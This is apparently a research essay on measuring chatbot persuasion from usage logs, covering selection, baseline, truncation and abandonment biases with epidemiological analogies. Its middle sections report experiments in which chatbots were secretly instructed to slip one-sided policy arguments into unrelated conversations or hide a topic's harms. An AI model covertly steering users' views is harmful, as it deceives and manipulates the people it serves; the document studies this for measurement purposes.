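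Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. The framework paper found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. Greater persuasiveness increases the effect on people who have the conversation, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to have it. Reach may also matter more than persuasiveness because it varies more, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out about digital content in general.

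Net influence also depends, according to that paper, on what AI persuasion displaces. Without the AI, the woman in the road-charge case might have learned about the discounts from an article in the local newspaper.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues used the same pool of participants to measure the effects of covert persuasion in fairly ordinary use and of an openly persuasive conversation. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use a chatbot platform the team had built. Of these, 4,423 enrolled and 3,160 were active enough to enter the experiment. Participants first used the platform for about four weeks, which let them get used to it and gave the researchers a record of what they normally talked about.

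In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks of treatment:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people got the unmodified chatbot.
- 632 people also got the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy as part of the final survey.

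The persuasive chatbots argued against the view each participant had expressed earlier. If a participant had no view either way, the researchers picked a side at random. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbots to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, then add one or two sentences supporting their side, at most once per conversation. If no such topic came up, the chatbots were to leave the policy out.

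The researchers chose basic income partly because everyday conversations offer chances to bring it up. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3%, the war in Iran in 0.7%, economic problems in 1.8%, and everyday money and work topics in 4.5%. The chatbot with secret instructions still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. But because participants averaged more than 60 conversations each, about 60% of the people using that chatbot encountered the policy at least once. Using the 3.4% figure as the share of people reached would therefore understate it by a factor of nearly 18.

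After eight weeks, the covert group's views were 0.034 standard deviations closer to the side the chatbot had argued than those of people who had used the unmodified chatbot. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) The 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. When the researchers reduced the answers to support or no support, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert group and 21 for the overt conversation.

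The 0.034 is an *intention-to-treat* effect, meaning that it compares everyone the researchers assigned to each group, whether or not they received the treatment. It therefore includes the 40% who never saw any mention of basic income. Excluding them would bring back the selection problem described earlier, since the researchers could not identify their counterparts in the other groups. The 0.034 is a per-user figure like the 0.144, but here the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, and it could bring up the topic itself.

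### Rarity or weakness

The covert effect could be small because few people received the argument, or because it had little effect on those who did. If the small number of recipients alone explained the result, people who received the argument should have moved about as far as people in the overt conversation.

Velez and colleagues checked this with the same division that turns 0.144 back into 3.0:

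effect on people who received the argument = effect of assignment on views / effect of assignment on the chance of receiving it.

Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the chance of receiving the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. This is less than the 60% who saw the policy mentioned, because the researchers counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067 (0.068 with unrounded inputs). Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion, leaving a factor of about five. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136, but even the upper bound is well under half of 0.36.

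The 0.068 is a *complier average causal effect*. Compliers are people who would receive the argument if and only if they were assigned to the covert group. The calculation requires two assumptions.

The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that assignment affects views only through receiving the argument. Some participants saw the chatbot mention basic income in a more even-handed way, and the calculation counts them as unexposed. If those mentions moved them towards the assigned side, the division wrongly attributes their movement to the people who got the full argument, and 0.068 is too high. It could also be too low, because the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and irritation about that may have cancelled some of the persuasion.

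*Monotonicity* is the assumption that nobody would receive the argument if assigned to the unmodified chatbot but miss it if assigned to the covert one. The assumption is easy to accept because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified chatbot had a conversation in which the chatbot argued the relevant side.

Even if both assumptions hold, the remaining factor of five depends on who was in each group as well as on how weak the covert message was. The 0.068 applies to people whose conversations offered an opening, while the 0.36 is an average over everyone who had the overt conversation. People who often discuss money and work may be easier or harder to persuade about basic income than others.

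But the messages did differ a great deal. In a covert conversation, the chatbot's sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. By the paper's counts, participants who received the argument at all received it in 2.7 conversations on average, so many of them may have read well over 100 words in total. But those words were spread over eight weeks, within answers about other topics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompting strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 percentage points per extra claim, and a chatbot limited to two sentences has little room for such claims.

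The two estimates also differ in timing, because the researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, whereas a covert argument could have come weeks before the final survey. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. If the overt effect on basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, only twice the covert estimate. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown how long the overt effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small. Fading could therefore explain much of the remaining gap, but their data can't show how much.

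### People with more openings

If repeating the argument makes it more persuasive, people whose conversations offer more openings for it should have shifted their views further toward it. But comparing people by how many covert arguments they received would introduce selection bias, because they partly determined that number themselves.

The researchers avoided this problem by using conversations from before the treatment started. They took each participant's conversations from the first four weeks, fed the opening turns to a chatbot with the secret instructions, and counted how often it argued its side. This "replay" predicts how exposed someone would be, and the treatment can't have affected it. Among people with the same predicted exposure, assignment to the covert group is still random.

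Covert-group participants in the top third of predicted exposure did receive more persuasive conversations, averaging 1.87, or 2.4 times the 0.78 in the bottom third. But the effect on their views was no larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in predicted exposure changed the treatment effect by −0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

This is weaker evidence against a dose effect than it first appears. The covert group averaged 1.21 persuasive conversations per person and moved by 0.034, or 0.028 per conversation. If every extra conversation added that much, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third. The standard error was 0.018 for the whole sample and larger for each third, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference of that size. Still, the replay makes it unlikely that a few more brief mentions would have brought the effect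 near 0.36.

In a different analysis, added after seeing the results, the researchers found larger effects among participants who had recently written something that could have led the covert chatbot to bring up basic income, whether or not it did.

| Final-survey respondents | Effect of assignment | Effect on those who received the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Opening in the previous 7 days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
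| Opening in the previous 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |

The pattern fits an effect that fades quickly. But Velez and colleagues say these estimates should not be treated as causal, because participants' own behaviour during the treatment determined their group. People who chat about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. The replay groups were fixed in advance, so they avoid this problem, but they don't show how recently anyone received an argument. The two results are compatible, because more openings over eight weeks may add little to the final measurement if most of the effect has worn off by then.

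An earlier pilot on the same platform gives some support to the idea that influence fades. For about a week in July, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two chatbots. When a user brought up social media, one chatbot praised its effect on mental health and the other gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations while it was running, 0.10 three weeks later and a statistically insignificant 0.03 by the final survey.

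The 0.17 is also five times the 0.034 effect on basic income, although both average over everyone assigned. The instructions were more forceful, telling the chatbot not to volunteer any harms and to steer its web searches towards favourable evidence. The researchers hadn't registered the pilot in advance, and participants were earning money for completing tasks on the platform at the time, so the result calls for some caution. Still, it is a reason not to treat 0.034 as the upper limit on the effect of covert persuasion.

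### From the experiment to the log

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in normal use. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. Midway through the treatment, the team added a lead story to the platform's daily digest and a set of conversation starters, both chosen to create opportunities to bring up basic income. People also hold less entrenched opinions on basic income than on abortion or immigration, so their views on it should be easier to change.

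Other features suggest that a determined company could have more influence than the experiment found. It could write pushier instructions or train a model specifically to persuade. Its users might have trusted it for years instead of four weeks, and they wouldn't have signed a consent form mentioning persuasive information. But a pushier chatbot might drive people away. Even with the restrained instructions, the covert group was 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using the platform, although it did not send significantly fewer messages during the experiment.

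Reach needs its own estimate, counted in people. A log is fairly good for this if it identifies users reliably. The analyst also has to include conversations in which the chatbot brought up the topic. A user who asks about parking and gets two sentences in favour of the road charge has been reached, even though she never raised the subject.

Influence across all users as they actually behave is in one respect easier to estimate than influence if everyone discussed the topic. The 9,520 users who never discuss the road charge each contribute zero to the 0.144 average, as long as the chatbot doesn't mention the charge to them, so the analyst doesn't need to know how they would have responded. The analyst still needs the average shift among users who raise the topic, and logs often don't include those users' later views.

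The experiment can't supply the missing figure. Velez and colleagues measured what happens when a chatbot slips an argument into a conversation about something else, while most users who raise a topic ask about it directly and get a whole reply about it. Their conversations are more like the experiment's overt persuasion, except that they chose to have them. The tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion therefore doesn't show how far to scale a log estimate up or down. The experiment also doesn't test whether changes in expressed stance measure influence, since its outcomes came from surveys.

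Reach also varies with the election calendar. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data from April and May 2026, found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states holding primary elections. On the day of the general election, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in contests that get little publicity, such as judicial races.

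An analyst can't account for such a surge by scaling up an old estimate, because the surge may change the mix of people who raise the topic. Suppose the city holds a referendum on the road charge, and the share of uncommitted users who raise it goes from 1% to 10%, while the share of engaged users goes from 20% to 40%. There are now 800 topic raisers of each type, for a total of 1,600, which is 3.3 times as many as before. Scaling the 0.144 up by 3.3 gives 0.48 points per user. The true figure is 0.8, because half of the topic raisers are now uncommitted, which raises the group's average shift from 3.0 to 5.0 points.

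## Why the first message is not a measure of prior belief

Even when a topic raiser keeps writing long enough to reveal a later view, an analyst needs an earlier one to subtract from it. Survey researchers get this *baseline* by asking people for their view before the interaction under study. Analysts who have only a log usually treat the user's first message on the topic as the baseline. That works if the message expresses the user's actual view, no AI has already influenced that view, and the user asked at a fairly typical moment.

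Many first messages express no view. "When does the road charge start?" could come from a supporter or an opponent. A classifier that must score it on the 0–100 scale will probably put it near 50. If a user whose support has always been 70 says so in her next message, the analyst records a 20-point shift that never happened. Leaving such users out removes the false shift but also limits the study to people who open with an opinion. Zu found that few users state one, even in political conversations.

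Other first messages express a view the user doesn't hold. Someone who types "Road charges are theft, aren't they?" may be checking whether the chatbot agrees with everything. As Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno point out in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a user might open several nearly identical conversations just to see what the system does. If a tester then states their real, more moderate view, the chatbot appears to have changed their mind.

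Even a returning user who is sincere and asks on an ordinary day can give a misleading baseline, because her view may come partly from a conversation with a chatbot last month. The woman who asked about her city's road charge suggested that it's unfair to people who can't afford it. That might be her own long-held view, a neighbour's objection that she wanted answered, or something another chatbot had told her.

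### Two histories that produce the same log

So far, engaged users in the invented population have shifted by only 2 points because they are hard to move. But the log would look the same if they were as easy to move as anyone else and had already moved most of the way in earlier, unlogged conversations. For example, an engaged user whose first logged message suggests support of 56 and whose last suggests 58 may have had lower support before those earlier conversations.

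| | Hard to move | Already moved |
|---|---|---|
| Support before any chatbot use | 56 | 50 |
| Shift in unlogged conversations | 0 | 6 |
| Support in first logged message | 56 | 56 |
| Support in last logged message | 58 | 58 |
| Total influence | 2 | 8 |

The logged messages are identical under the two histories, so no classifier or statistical model can use them to determine which history occurred, however many such users there are. Across the 480 users who raised the topic, the chatbot's total influence averages 3.0 points if the engaged users are hard to persuade and 8.0 points if their views have already shifted.

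Two points is the correct estimate of the logged conversation's effect either way. The history matters for estimating how much the chatbot has changed people's views since they started using it, or what would happen in a city where nobody had used one. Having everyone in that city discuss the charge with a chatbot would shift views by an average of 6.8 points if engaged people are hard to move, and 8 points if they aren't.

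### Users who were there before the log

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study a drug in people who have been taking it for years. They have separate names for several things that can go wrong.

*Left truncation* means that people whose outcome came before the records began are missing. For example, *Conditions for bias from differential left truncation* (2007) explains that studies of miscarriage that recruit pregnant women miss an unknown number of pregnancies that ended before enrolment. In the already-moved history, suppose that all 2,000 engaged users had the earlier conversations, and that 1,600 of them learned what they wanted to know and never mentioned the charge again. The logged conversations about the charge omit these 1,600 people and their 6-point shifts. If all shifts were counted, the chatbot's total influence would average 1.344 points across the 10,000 users,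 more than nine times the 0.144 that the log would give even with perfect measurement.

The data include the 400 engaged users who came back, but most of their shift happened too early to appear. *Bias Due to Left Truncation and Left Censoring in Longitudinal Studies* calls this *left censoring*. Other researchers use "left truncation" for any missing early history. *Left truncation results in substantial bias of the relation between time-dependent exposures* uses the term this way and simulates the effect of missing history on drug studies. When the history was missing at random, estimates of a drug's immediate effect were still right, but estimates of the effect of first-time use were too small and those of cumulative effects were too large.

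Chatbot logs could produce the same pattern. The 2 points are right for the logged conversation but too small as an estimate of the effect of a first conversation. In the already-moved history, a user who had only one earlier conversation shifted by 6 points in it. An analyst can also overestimate cumulative effects by comparing long-standing users with non-users in a survey and attributing the whole difference to the logged conversations. If the log has only three of ten conversations, each will look more than three times as influential as it was.

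*Prevalent users* are people who were already taking a drug when the study began. *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials* (Ray, 2003) shows how including them can reverse a result, using a hypothetical group of women on hormone replacement therapy. Their rate of serious heart disease is 10 per 1,000 in the first year of therapy and 2 per 1,000 in each later year, compared with a steady 4 per 1,000 among women who don't take it. Following women from the day they start gives an overall rate of 5.2, slightly worse than no therapy. Adding 10,000 women who have already taken the hormones for more than a year lowers the rate to 2.6. The therapy now appears to protect the heart because the added women are all past the dangerous first year.

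Most people in a chatbot log are prevalent users too. If a chatbot's arguments move people most when they first hear them, a log full of established users will understate its influence on newcomers. But established users also liked the chatbot enough to stay. In another of Ray's examples, 10,000 people start a drug each year and half of them give up within the year. A study that admits existing users in the fifth year would have 25,000 people who keep taking the drug and only 5,000 who give up, although equal numbers of each start every year. If people who stay with a chatbot trust it more than those who leave, a log will overstate its influence on newcomers.

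A related problem is *depletion of susceptibles*, in which the people most sensitive to a treatment have dropped out of the group that researchers can still observe. Moride's thesis, *Exposure characterization and risk assessment in pharmacoepidemiology* (1992), an early study of this problem, compared 244 elderly Quebec patients admitted with bleeding in the upper digestive tract with 615 admitted for other reasons. Recent use of anti-inflammatory painkillers multiplied the odds of bleeding by about 23 among people with no earlier prescription in the past three years, but only by about 3 among those who had taken them before. Moride's explanation was that people who couldn't tolerate the drugs had already stopped taking them. The difference between first-time and past users was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the estimate of 23 depends on nine first-time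 users, only one of them in the comparison group, and has a confidence interval of 2.8 to 200.

According to *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, susceptible people may be missing either because they stopped the treatment or because they had the outcome before the study began. Similarly, people who disliked a chatbot's political slant may have left before the log starts, so it misses any backlash, while people who were easy to persuade may still be using the chatbot but have already been persuaded, so their views have little room to change further. These two effects bias the estimate in opposite directions, and we can't tell from a log that starts late which is larger.

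### Asking at an unusual moment

Even a sincere newcomer may ask at an unusual moment, because users choose when to ask. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, an analyst selected the most hostile opening messages and so collected people who were having a bad day. Users' timing can create the same problem even when the analyst doesn't select anyone.

Patients tend to join a therapy study when their symptoms are at their worst, so their scores at enrolment are worse than usual, according to *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies*. *The need to control for regression to the mean* points out that a treatment started then will almost always seem to work, even if it does nothing. People may likewise ask a chatbot about a vaccine just after reading an alarming story, or about their marriage on the night of a quarrel.

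Suppose an engaged user's support for the road charge is usually about 56, but she first asks the chatbot about it when her doubts are strongest and her support is 52. The chatbot raises her support by 2 points. When she writes again a week later, her doubts have passed and her support is 58. The log shows a shift of 6 points, three times the true influence. If she had first asked when she was unusually enthusiastic, at 60, the chatbot would appear to have lowered her support by 2 points.

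A passing mood is mainly a problem when the two messages are days apart, since it has little time to change in a six-minute chat. But someone can exaggerate at first and then word their view more carefully within a minute.

Medical trials deal with the problem by giving some patients a placebo, because those patients' symptoms also drift back to normal. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to give users one of two replies at random. Both groups' views should drift back by the same amount, so the difference between the groups reflects the replies, as long as the researchers can measure everyone's later view. But this shows only how the effect of one reply compares with that of the other.

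### Early habits and who stays

The wording of a first message also depends on habits the user has picked up from other conversations. Zhu and colleagues studied these habits in 139,535 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, involving 7,955 users identified by scrambled IP address. They looked only at opening messages and separated the task from the phrases around it, such as "please" or "can you". Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, about two for every three conversations, but settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five conversations.

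A stance classifier could easily mistake habitual phrasing for a sign of what someone believes. Someone who starts every request with "could you maybe explain" isn't necessarily in doubt about the road charge. Phrasing can also change when the model changes. The 246 users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their wording again, so an update could change people's opening messages without changing their views.

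Users tended to keep using phrases from their early conversations. Those who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Early use may have formed a habit, or some people may say "please" to everyone. The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a regression that gives each user a personal tendency to use the word, and the association remained very strong. But this kind of model assumes that the personal tendency is unrelated to early use, and habitually polite people are the most likely to say "please" early on. The regression therefore can't rule out habitual politeness as the explanation.

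Users who varied their phrasing more in early conversations also tended to stay longer. The researchers measured this variation on a scale where identical texts score 0 and a user's neighbouring conversations typically differ by about 0.1. Each 0.01 increase in the average difference among a user's first four conversations was associated with about 5.6% more remaining days of use.

This correlation is good evidence that people who stayed already differed from people who soon left within their first few conversations. Established users are therefore not a random sample of everyone who starts. But the correlation can't show that exploring makes people stay. Someone with a varied job might phrase requests in more ways and also have more reasons to come back, and a few good early answers might encourage both exploring and returning. Zhu and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, and *Long-term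 Measurements* (2026) notes that logs in general are much closer to real life than laboratory studies but are not designed to identify causes.

The study also measured phrasing, not beliefs, so it doesn't show whether people who stay are easier or harder to persuade. It left out anyone with three or fewer conversations, so the people who gave up fastest are missing here too.

### Substitutes for the missing baseline

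**New accounts.** Epidemiologists usually exclude prevalent users. In the *new-user design* that Ray recommends, researchers include only people who start the drug after a set period without it, follow them from the day they start, and record their characteristics just before that day. This restriction can change a study's result. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* describes a study of whether thiazides, a class of blood-pressure drug, contribute to tooth decay. The analysis that included prevalent users suggested that the drugs did harm, but the new-user analysis found no significant difference.

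For a chatbot, the analyst would keep only people with new accounts. Suppose these include 40 of the 400 engaged topic raisers. The 40 will shift by 2 points each if engaged people are hard to move, but by 8 if the other 360 had already moved. This would show which explanation is true, provided that people with new accounts are new to AI. If half of the 40 had already moved 6 points while using another company's chatbot, they would shift by only 2 more. The average for the 40 would then be 5, and the analyst couldn't distinguish them from genuine newcomers who each shift by 5.

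Zhu and colleagues warn that it is becoming impossible to recruit truly naive users. The people still opening their first accounts have also waited longer than everyone else, and may be more sceptical of AI. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the design that compares new users of one treatment with new users of another. Comparing new users of one chatbot with new users of another would avoid comparing AI users with non-users, but researchers would still learn little about people who signed up years ago.

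A looser version keeps established users if they haven't discussed the topic recently. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* calls the period that researchers check for earlier use a *look-back period*. The looser version assumes that any earlier influence has worn off by the end of this period. A month probably isn't long enough, since more than a third of the initial effect remained after a month in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A longer period would leave more time for the effect to fade, but it would also exclude the people who discuss the topic most often.

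An analyst can compare users who were alike before they first mentioned the road charge, for instance in where they lived or whether they had asked about commuting. The aim is to avoid adjusting for something the chatbot has already changed. Ray describes the same difficulty with hormone therapy. The therapy improves cholesterol, but women who choose it may have had better cholesterol to begin with. Adjusting for cholesterol measured during treatment removes part of the therapy's effect, but ignoring it may attribute the women's better health to the therapy. Opening stance has the same problem. In the already-moved history, treating two users who both open at 56 as equivalent hides the 6 points by which the chatbot had already moved one of them.

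Matching or weighting on earlier features solves this problem only if AI hasn't influenced those features too, and it helps only if they predict people's views. A user's country and state predict very little about their view of a road charge. Richer features require a long history of conversations, so they are mostly available for established users, whom the restriction to new accounts excludes. An analyst therefore can't get the full benefit of both richer features and the restriction to new accounts from the same people.

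**Recalled views.** A company could ask users what they thought of the charge before they discussed it. This requires users to remember accurately, whatever they think now. If a user who moved from 50 to 58 remembers starting at 55, the measured shift will be 3 points instead of 8. A user who feels manipulated might instead remember starting below 50, which would overstate the shift.

In Moride's hospital data, a history of stomach trouble roughly doubled the odds of bleeding when the history came from insurance records of past procedures, but multiplied them by more than five when it came from patients' charts. Doctors had probably asked bleeding patients about earlier stomach problems more carefully than they asked other patients, such as those with a broken hip. A survey about AI persuasion could similarly make people who changed their minds search their memories harder than people who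 didn't. It would also reach only people willing to answer, who may not include those who have stopped using the chatbot.

A language model could infer a user's earlier view from what she wrote about parking, taxes or buses before she mentioned the charge. Testing such inferences requires people whose views researchers already know. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating individual people's reasoning, asked participants to rate their stances from 1 to 10 and then had a chatbot question them about their reasons. Models try to infer a participant's stance from 8 to 20 of these question-and-answer pairs, and the benchmark compares the result with the participant's own rating. Messages in an ordinary log are much less informative because nobody asked questions to bring out the user's view.

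Predicting the shift directly doesn't avoid the problem either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), researchers had language models predict how far a conversation would move someone's belief, but the prompts included the person's initial rating from 0 to 100, which conversation logs don't contain.

Inferring prior beliefs from old messages works only if earlier AI replies haven't influenced those messages, and if a method that succeeds with survey participants also succeeds with ordinary users. It also works better for people who write a lot and reveal their opinions. A company could test the method by asking a random sample of users about the road charge before they raise it, then comparing their answers with the model's estimates. Only 4.8% of the sample would normally go on to raise the charge, so checking the estimates for those users would take a large survey. The survey might also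 prompt some people to bring up the charge with the chatbot.

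## How abandoned and short conversations distort estimates

Influence is hard to measure when a user *abandons* a conversation, meaning that they leave after an AI reply without having written anything that reveals their later view of the topic. The second user in the road-charge case did this by reading the reply and closing the window. Someone who typed only "thanks" before leaving would also have abandoned the conversation, because people thank chatbots they disagree with.

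Logs record when messages were sent but not when a user left, so analysts have to decide how long a silence must last before they count a conversation as over. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 minutes, a convention in the search industry. If a woman reads about a road charge in a chatbot conversation, talks it over at dinner and returns two hours later with a different opinion, that rule counts one abandoned conversation and one new one. An analyst who can't link the two will miss her change of mind.

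Suppose four people get the same reply in favour of the charge and write nothing more. One wanted to know about discounts and got the answer. Another thinks the reply is propaganda. A third used to oppose the charge and now supports it, but doesn't say so. The fourth stopped because he had to get off a train. The log contains only one question and one reply for each person, so it doesn't show how the reply affected them.

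### What silence can mean

Search companies have studied this problem for years, because people who find their answer on the results page have no need to click a link. They call it *good abandonment* when someone leaves satisfied without clicking. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) lists satisfaction, dissatisfaction, interruption and aimless browsing among the reasons people leave.

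Trained judges in a study by Hwang and colleagues watched video recordings of search sessions. Of 1,895 abandoned searches, in which the user left without clicking, they rated 53.2% successful and the rest unsuccessful. In this sample, abandonment was therefore almost useless for telling whether a search had worked. These percentages don't estimate the rates for web search in general, because the team deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret.

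The team then trained a model to make the same judgment from scrolling, time on the page and reworded searches. On abandoned searches it reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. An analyst of public chat logs would probably do worse, because those logs contain no scrolling data. Influence is also harder to infer than search success, which is what the judges rated, because a person can successfully find out when the road charge starts without changing their opinion of it.

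Some systems treat abandonment as though its meaning were clear. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of dissatisfaction in conversations with AI agents. It classes an abrupt ending as an explicit, high-confidence sign, with the same weight as a thumbs-down click. That may be reasonable when someone asks an agent to fetch figures from a database and leaves before getting them. In a conversation about politics, the same rule would record the woman who came to believe the charge, but left without saying so, as dissatisfied.

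### Reasons for stopping, and the bias from each

*Informative stopping* is stopping that depends on the user's view or on how the AI's reply affected it. In the invented population, 480 users raise the road charge. Suppose that 75% of the 80 uncommitted ones and 25% of the 400 engaged ones write again after the chatbot's reply, perhaps because uncommitted users have more questions. That gives 60 uncommitted and 100 engaged continuers, 160 in all, and their average shift is

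(60 × 8 + 100 × 2) / 160 = 4.25 points.

The average shift for all 480 topic raisers is 3.0 points, so abandonment raises the estimate by 1.25 points. The covariance formula for topic selection gives the same error. If w is a topic raiser's chance of writing again and s is their shift, the error is Cov(w, s) / E[w] = 0.417 / 0.333 = 1.25.

The continuers' average of 4.25 points is closer than 3.0 to the 6.8 points that all 10,000 users would average if they discussed the charge, but only by luck. Topic selection filled the log with engaged users, and abandonment then removed most of them. If instead 25% of the uncommitted users and 75% of the engaged users wrote again, continuers would average 2.4 points, and the two biases would add up rather than partly cancel.

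In this example, stopping depends only on whether a user is uncommitted or engaged, so a company that recorded this could correct the average. Correcting it is much harder when people leave because of the shift itself. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply that shifts some of them by 16 points and has no effect on the rest. Half of them write again, and 125 of these 500 have shifted, for an average of 4 points. If people left regardless of whether they had shifted, then about 250 of the original 1,000 shifted and the true average is also 4. But the true average is 8 if 500 shifted and most of them left because they had nothing more to ask. The log, including the share of people who wrote again, is the same in both cases.

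The direction of the error depends on why people leave.

| Why the user stopped | Shift missing from the log | Average shift among continuers |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated interruption | Much like everyone else's | About right |
| Persuaded, with nothing left to argue about | Large | Too low |
| Unmoved and bored | Near zero | Too high |
| Annoyed into opposing the charge | Negative | Too high |
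| Got the fact they wanted | Large or near zero | Too low or too high |

Even interruptions can bias estimates, because the people who are interrupted may hold different views from those who aren't. For example, people who ask an AI about a charge on drivers while riding a bus get interrupted when they reach their stop, and bus passengers may like the charge more than drivers do.

Delays can also change who stays. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examines everyday use of a single chatbot, where users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. They were 2.2 percentage points less likely to continue after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth. The size of the effect depends a lot on the method, though, and for first replies an analysis based on congestion couldn't distinguish it from zero. Still, if a company compares a long reply about the road charge with a short one, the long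 reply may lose some impatient readers if it takes longer to arrive, regardless of its argument.

Short conversations also hide part of the chatbot's influence on people who do write again. The user's second message can reflect the chatbot's first reply but not its second, and no log contains a reaction to the final reply. In the road-charge case, the woman's last message came before the chatbot listed cities with discounts. If the list persuaded her completely, her recorded shift is too small. The invented population leaves out this problem, because the analyst always sees the full shift of 8 or 2 points. If the 60 uncommitted continuers had shown only the first 4 of their 8 points before leaving, the continuers' average would have been 2.75 instead of 4.25, and the estimate would have been slightly too low instead of too high.

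### When the reply affects who stays

Companies and researchers often want to compare two chatbot replies to find out which is more persuasive. Fresh and Shin use the term *opening message effect* for the difference in later views between people who get one first message from a chatbot and people who get another. Comparing only the people who continue the conversation can give a badly wrong estimate of this effect.

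Suppose a company randomly gives reply X to 1,000 users and reply Y to another 1,000. Each group contains 500 firm users and 500 wavering users. Among those who write again, 20% of firm users and 60% of wavering users will express agreement with the road charge. Neither reply changes anyone's view. After X, 80% of each kind write again. Y is blunter, so only 20% of firm users write again after it, but 80% of wavering users do.

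| | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm users who write again | 400 | 100 |
| Wavering users who write again | 400 | 400 |
| Continuers who express agreement | 320 of 800 (40%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |

In a hypothetical experiment, users are randomly assigned reply X or reply Y, and agreement is measured only among those who write again. Reply Y appears to persuade an extra 12% of users, but only because it drives away people who disagree. If everyone had written again, agreement would have been 40% in both groups. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias because writing again is a collider, meaning that both the reply and the firmness of the user's view affect it.

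Dividing by everyone who got each reply does not fix this, because it counts silence as a lack of agreement. The figures become 32% for X and 26% for Y, which makes Y look 6 points *less* persuasive. These percentages correctly measure how often each reply leads to a written statement of agreement, but they are wrong as measures of belief, because 20% of the firm users and 60% of the wavering users who left would also have expressed agreement.

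The company can see a sign of possible bias here, because 80% of users write again after X and only 50% after Y. But equal rates wouldn't prove that the comparison is fair. If Y kept 60% of firm users and every wavering user, 80% would write again after both replies, yet agreement after Y would be 45%. The comparison would be fair among people who would write again whichever reply they got, but each user gets only one, so the log doesn't show who those people are.

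### Refusals and who writes again

The example assumes that what a chatbot writes affects who stays. The best evidence for this comes from Kireyev's RAW study, which uses the randomness in a chatbot's output to estimate what happens when a model refuses a request. Kireyev studied 354,127 conversations with 15 models from the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat logs. Four of the models appear in two samples each, which makes 19 groups.

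Refusals are rare on harmless topics, so the analysis covers only conversations whose first message got at least a slight warning from an automatic moderation tool. A language model judged whether the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. Kireyev estimated

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

where Y(1) and Y(0) record whether the user would write again after a refusal and after an answer, and T = 1 marks conversations in which the model did refuse. It is the average effect of a refusal on the people who actually got one.

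Ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contain the same request, word for word, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once, presumably by chance.

Most prompts don't have exact copies, so Kireyev represented each one by its moderation score and 1,024 numbers that capture its content. Statistical models then predicted how likely the AI was to refuse and how likely the user was to write again if it answered. For one of the nine refusals, the predicted chance of writing again after an answer was 29%, and the user left, so the calculation counts a loss of 0.29. The calculation also uses conversations the AI did answer to correct errors in these predictions, giving more weight to those whose prompts resemble the refused ones.

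A raw comparison would have been misleading because people with risky requests tended to leave sooner whatever the model replied. Among users of Koala-13b, those who got a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to write again, but the adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points. Kireyev had enough data for a fairly precise estimate in 13 of the 19 groups.

| Model and source of conversations | Effect of refusal on writing again (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
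|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
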